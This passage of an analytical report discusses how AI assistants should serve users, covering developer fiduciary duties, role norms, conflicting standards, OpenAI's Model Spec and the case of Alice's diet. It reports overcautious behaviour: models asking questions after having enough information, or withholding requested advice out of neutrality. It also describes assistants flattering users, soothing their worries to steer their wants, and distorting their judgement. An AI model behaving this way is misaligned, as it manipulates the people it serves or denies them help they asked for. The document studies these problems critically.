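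A general-purpose assistant may take dictation in the morning, teach statistics in the afternoon and listen to someone's worries at night. It has to work out which role it is in before that role's norms can guide it.

### Duties the developer owes

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) takes standards from law and business ethics. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, makes decisions about things that matter greatly to another person who cannot adequately protect themselves. Lange argues that the developer of an AI assistant can be a fiduciary for its users, so the duties fall on the company, not the AI.

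The argument starts from three facts about long-term use. The developer controls how the assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it changes. Users cannot inspect the training or check whose interests the assistant serves. They also come to rely on it as they share information and build habits around it. These facts alone do not make the developer a fiduciary, since employers also have a lot of control over their employees' interests without being fiduciaries. For Lange, the deciding fact is that the developer has invited users to rely on the product by designing it to present itself as acting for them. The developer of a general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months and trusted with personal details would therefore be a fiduciary, but the developer of a model that people download and run on their own computers might not be.

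Lange derives four duties:

| Duty | What the developer owes the user | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Not to put its own interests ahead of the user's | Training the assistant to prolong conversations because usage brings in revenue |
| Care | Competent and informed judgement, which includes looking for harm | Failing to monitor for harms that build up too slowly for a user to notice |
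| Good faith | To use its power over the product only for purposes that fit the relationship | Redesigning the assistant around the developer's own idea of a good life |
| Candour | To disclose what users need to know to protect themselves | Changing the assistant's memory or personality without notice |

A developer can breach these duties without harming anyone. A trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture she profits from has done wrong even if the venture succeeds, because nobody can rely on her judgement when she has such a conflict of interest.

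This gives the fiduciary approach an advantage in the version of Alice's story where the assistant soothes her worries until she is content to eat badly. The assistant's behavior is hard to fault under preference matching, because Alice approves in the end. Under Lange's approach, the verdict depends on why the developer trained the assistant that way. Loyalty requires training on signals that track real benefit to the user. Satisfaction is an imperfect sign of benefit, so relying on it is at first a failure of competence, which falls under care. It becomes disloyal if the developer knows that satisfied users are becoming worse off and does nothing because a correction would reduce engagement. These judgments don't require deciding which of Alice's selves is right.

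Fiduciary law requires a fiduciary to eliminate a conflict of interest if possible, and otherwise to prevent it from affecting their judgement. If they can do neither, they must stop the activity. Lange thinks that keeping a conflict from affecting judgement is harder for AI developers than for financial advisers. An adviser's commission is separate from the advice, whereas the engagement figures that earn a developer money may be closely tied to what the system learns to maximize.

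The duties give much less guidance on what is in a user's interest. Loyalty prevents a developer from choosing whichever option pays better, but a perfectly loyal developer with no stake in what Alice eats would still have to decide whether the plan she made or the dinner she is asking for is in her interest.

### Alice and Sartre's student

The four parts of the good-assistant ideal give the following advice in the report's two hardest cases.

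| Standard | Alice asks for fast food | Sartre's student asks for help |
|---|---|---|
| Not presuming to know | Ask whether her plan has changed | Don't infer an answer from his earlier choices |
| Neutrality about hard choices | Explain the options without pretending that one is clearly right | Set out what each choice would involve, and recommend neither |
| Respect for values and their growth | Remind her of the plan, and let her revise it | Help him work out what loyalty and solidarity mean to him |
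| Respect for others | Little at stake | Take his mother and the people he might fight beside seriously |

These standards settle most of what an assistant should do for the student. They rule out giving him firm advice because one option has improved slightly, or asking him the same question until he gives in. They require accurate information about the war and his mother's situation. They leave open what he should do with his life, which he should decide himself.

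*AI Agents and Hard Choices* suggests why people might trust an assistant more for behaving like this. If the student had found his choice easy, we would suspect that something was wrong with him, and we may feel similarly about a machine that never finds a choice hard. An assistant that answered confidently within a second would seem not to have understood the problem.

Alice's case is less settled. Under the standards, the assistant may not soothe her worries to change what she wants, or order a salad while telling her that a burger is on its way. It must also remind her of the plan. But if she still asks for the burger after the reminder, respect for her values supports both ordering it and holding to the plan. Her plan expresses a value that can take priority over an immediate request, yet values may also change, and even drift counts as an acceptable way for them to change.

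Knowing the assistant's role helps if the role is narrow. A food-delivery app should take Alice's order. A coach she uses to help her keep to a diet has good reason to refuse, because she chose it for moments like this. A general-purpose assistant does both jobs for her, and she hasn't told it which comes first.

### When standards conflict

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* argues that role norms cannot replace preferences as a target because they have gaps too. A role usually comes with several standards, and there may be no exact way to weigh them against each other. In the paper's example, a group of ethics experts agrees, with complete certainty, on all the values an AI should serve. The experts could also agree that no single set of weights on those values is correct. Some choices would then be hard even without uncertainty or disagreement.

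Its example of liver transplants shows how this can happen in a well-defined role. Offering a donor's liver across a wide area helps the sickest patients and makes access fairer between regions, but longer journeys cost more and put the organ at greater risk. Researchers used American transplant records to simulate hundreds of policies. One ranks patients by medical urgency, minus a penalty for distance.

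Suppose one patient has an urgency score of 35 and is 800 km away, while another scores 30 and is 100 km away. With a penalty of 1 point per 100 km, their totals are 27 and 29, so the nearer patient gets the liver. With a penalty of half a point, the totals are 31 and 29.5, so the farther patient gets it. Once officials have fixed the penalty, each liver has a definite recipient. The simulations can eliminate penalties that are worse in every respect, but officials must choose among the rest.

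A defender of role norms can reply that an assistant needs a standard for how to help, which can rank its possible replies without ranking the person's options. By the standards of good assistance, a fair account of both joining the Free French and staying at home is better than a confident push towards either, even though those standards do not rank the two paths.

This reply often works, but not always. Suppose two standards apply to Alice's request: respect for what she is asking now and support for her plan. Suppose also that any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 on the first standard is acceptable. The scores are invented.

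| What the assistant does | Respect for her request | Support for her plan | Total at weight 0.4 | Total at weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders the fast food at once | 9 | 2 | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| Refuses | 2 | 8 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Reminds her, then does as she says | 8 | 5 | 6.2 | 6.8 |

Ordering at once and refusing are incommensurable, because each is better than the other at one end of the range of acceptable weights. This doesn't affect the choice here, because reminding her is better than both at every weight in that range.

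Now suppose Alice had explained that reminders never work on her, and that this was why she wanted the assistant to refuse. The reminder's score for supporting her plan falls from 5 to 2, and its totals fall to 4.4 and 5.6, which makes it worse than ordering immediately under both weights. The assistant has to choose between ordering and refusing, and the standards do not determine which, so the objection is correct about this version of the case.

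A strict order of priority between standards would close the gap, and *AI Agents and Hard Choices* accepts that its objection does not apply to theories with such an ordering. But one standard would then always win, however little is at stake. Alice could never bind herself to a plan if her current requests always came first, and she could never release herself from one if plans always did.

Developers can also fill a gap in the standards with a convention, such as a waiting period before Alice can cancel her instruction. Nobody could show that 24 hours is better than 12 or 36, but Alice can read the rule before she relies on it and ask for a different one. People can accept an arbitrary rule they know in advance more easily than an arbitrary decision about tonight's dinner, because they can plan around the rule. Role norms can therefore still be a useful target despite their gaps, but someone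 has to choose a rule to fill each gap and should not present it as something the user already preferred.

### Who sets the standards

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in an AI system to negotiate its standards. Ideally, developers would be able to justify the standards to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. In one of their examples, most users may say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories. But the users' wishes are not enough, because the copyright holders also have a claim, and it may be right to give them a veto. When developers collect judgements about what is harmful, they might similarly give priority to the people most exposed to the harm.

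Actual agreement will often be impossible to get, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers could use standards people *would* agree on if they bargained. They also expect people to agree on general principles more easily than on a ranking of all possible outcomes. Where an AI system has little effect on anyone else, they think little is lost if each person has an assistant aligned with their own goals.

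That last suggestion works for most of what Alice eats. She has the strongest claim to decide how an assistant should treat her, and it would be strange to let other people vote on her dinner. But the standards she sets are a kind of higher-order preference, and those can also be incomplete or change. She will still need defaults, written by somebody else, for cases she never considered.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* objects that the alternatives to preference data depend more on experts and are therefore less democratic. The moral graph is a partial answer, since its values came from interviews with ordinary people, but the researchers wrote the questions and chose the definition of wisdom.

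In practice, companies set most of the standards. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how it wants its models to behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains this chain of command. The company's goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. If it trained them to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a good reason not to let a model choose which instructions to follow, but it doesn't make the defaults neutral. When OpenAI decides whether an assistant should tell a user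 that they will probably regret an email before it sends it for them, the company makes a small moral judgement for all its users at once.

Lange would limit how developers use this power once people rely on a product. Suppose a developer decides that users would be better off with an assistant that challenges them more. It expects to lose business, announces the change in advance and explains its reasons. Lange thinks the developer has satisfied loyalty, care and candour, but has still breached good faith, because people signed up for an assistant and did not authorize the developer to improve them. The change would be wrong even if the developer were right about what is good for them, just as a trustee would be wrong to invest according to her own ideology, even if she did so skilfully.

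Lange allows changes that the law requires, or that prevent abuse or protect children. For other changes made for users' own good, developers would need a stronger justification and should consider leaving the old behaviour available as a setting.

This is a useful check on developers, but flattery is a difficult case for it. Some users like an assistant that agrees with them, and never authorized anyone to make it more critical. Lange can answer that flattery is a failure of candour and that training for it was disloyal from the start, so the developer is correcting its own breach. This answer is persuasive when the flattery is obvious. In milder cases, somebody has to judge whether users cannot see that they are being flattered or simply like a friendly tone. Lange accepts that the developer makes this judgement, and would submit it to independent review.

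### Warning without overruling

OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in October 2026, asks models to be faithful to what people intend, keep harm low, be honest and open, support people's agency, and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement when their instructions do not cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

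Some of this is close to the role-norm proposal. According to Newsroom America's summary, care includes following relevant social and professional norms. In an earlier version, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI compared its models to a high-integrity human assistant who helps people make their own best decisions. Much of the job description is the same in the new Spec, although it calls the model GPT instead of "the assistant" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

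When a request is unclear, the assistant should consider what the person means as well as the literal wording. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the advice that the model should cover every plausible meaning if possible, and otherwise ask or offer a safer alternative. If the traveller wants information, the assistant can describe both Lisbon and Barcelona. But to make the booking, it has to ask or find a reservation that the traveller can cancel.

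Under a new part of the Spec about context, models may use past conversations and memories as evidence of what someone wants, but they should not generalize too far from them or let them override the details of a request. A traveller who has always chosen cheap hotels and now asks for a luxurious one should get a luxurious one. This is sensible for habits that an assistant has observed. Alice's case is harder because she explicitly told the assistant how to treat her later requests. The assistant then has two instructions from the same person, and the chain of command ranks OpenAI, developers and users, but does not rank Alice's earlier instruction against her later one.

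The Spec aims for a middle course between literal obedience and paternalism when a user's long-term interests are at stake. A model that only follows instructions literally, or that seeks immediate approval, is of little use in cases the user did not foresee, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgement with its own. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model may raise this and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

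This rule limits how an assistant may use informed preferences. A prediction that Alice would regret the burger gives the assistant a reason to say something, but does not entitle it to cancel her order. The rule avoids much of the difficulty with ideal advisers, because a user who is warned wrongly is briefly annoyed but still gets dinner. It is less helpful to someone who, like Alice, asked for more than a warning.

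Mowshowitz sums up OpenAI's position as warning people about their mistakes and then letting them go ahead. His main criticism is that several considerations already settle many of the new examples, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email example seems open to this criticism, since a brief question before sending takes little time and few people would object to it. An example in which the user had earlier asked the model to block such emails, but now wanted this one sent, would show much more about how OpenAI wants its models to choose.

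Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models as emphasizing character and virtue, in contrast to the rules of action in OpenAI's Spec. For an assistant with one principal, each approach has a clear advantage. A model with good character might infer that Alice never meant her diet to spoil her sister's wedding, although no rule mentions weddings. But Alice can look up a rule before she relies on it, which she can't do with a model's judgement.

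Staying neutral can be paternalistic too. Suppose the student says that he has thought for weeks, knows all the facts, and just wants to be told what to do. In the ideal that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe, the assistant stays agnostic about which choice is best. If it refuses to answer for that reason, it withholds the help he asked for because of its own view of how he ought to decide. It could instead pick an option and tell him that it isn't claiming that option is best. He might notice relief or disappointment, which would tell him something that no list of considerations had. An assistant can do this without hesitation when someone is choosing a holiday. For the student, it should probably first check that he isn't asking because he is exhausted.

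### How models behave

Measurements suggest that current models can fail these standards by doing too little as well as by doing too much. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-6-Astra made most of its errors on tasks where it should have acted, though unclear formatting probably caused some of them. Still, a model that has learned not to presume may keep asking questions after it has enough information, which would soon get a human assistant dismissed.

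Sharma and colleagues looked for the opposite failure, in which an AI distorts a user's judgement. Severe cases were rare, but Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) reports that the potential for them appears to be increasing. Any increase could come from changes in who uses the model, what they discuss, or the model itself.

Users also rated the more worrying conversations above average. This makes it harder to teach a model the standards of its role through ordinary feedback. An annotator following guidelines might mark a reply down for telling someone what to feel, while the person who received it gives it a thumbs-up. If a developer trains on both, the user's approval can cancel out the annotator's judgement.

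It is harder to measure whether a model responds well when people change their minds. A test that checks only whether the model follows someone's newest preference gives full marks to a model that always obeys the last message, even when that means letting Alice abandon her plan in the middle of a craving. A better test would use pairs of cases with the same final request. In one, the user has calmly replaced an old instruction. In the other, the user has asked the assistant to refuse such requests and has said how to cancel that instruction, but has not cancelled it. A model that always obeys the last message would get every case of the first kind right and every case of the second kind wrong, and a model that always sticks to the original instruction would do the reverse. Both would score 50%, and only a model that kept track of what the user had authorized could do much better. The scorer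 would not have to decide whether the user's earlier or later preference was right, because the user would have said in advance how to change the rule.
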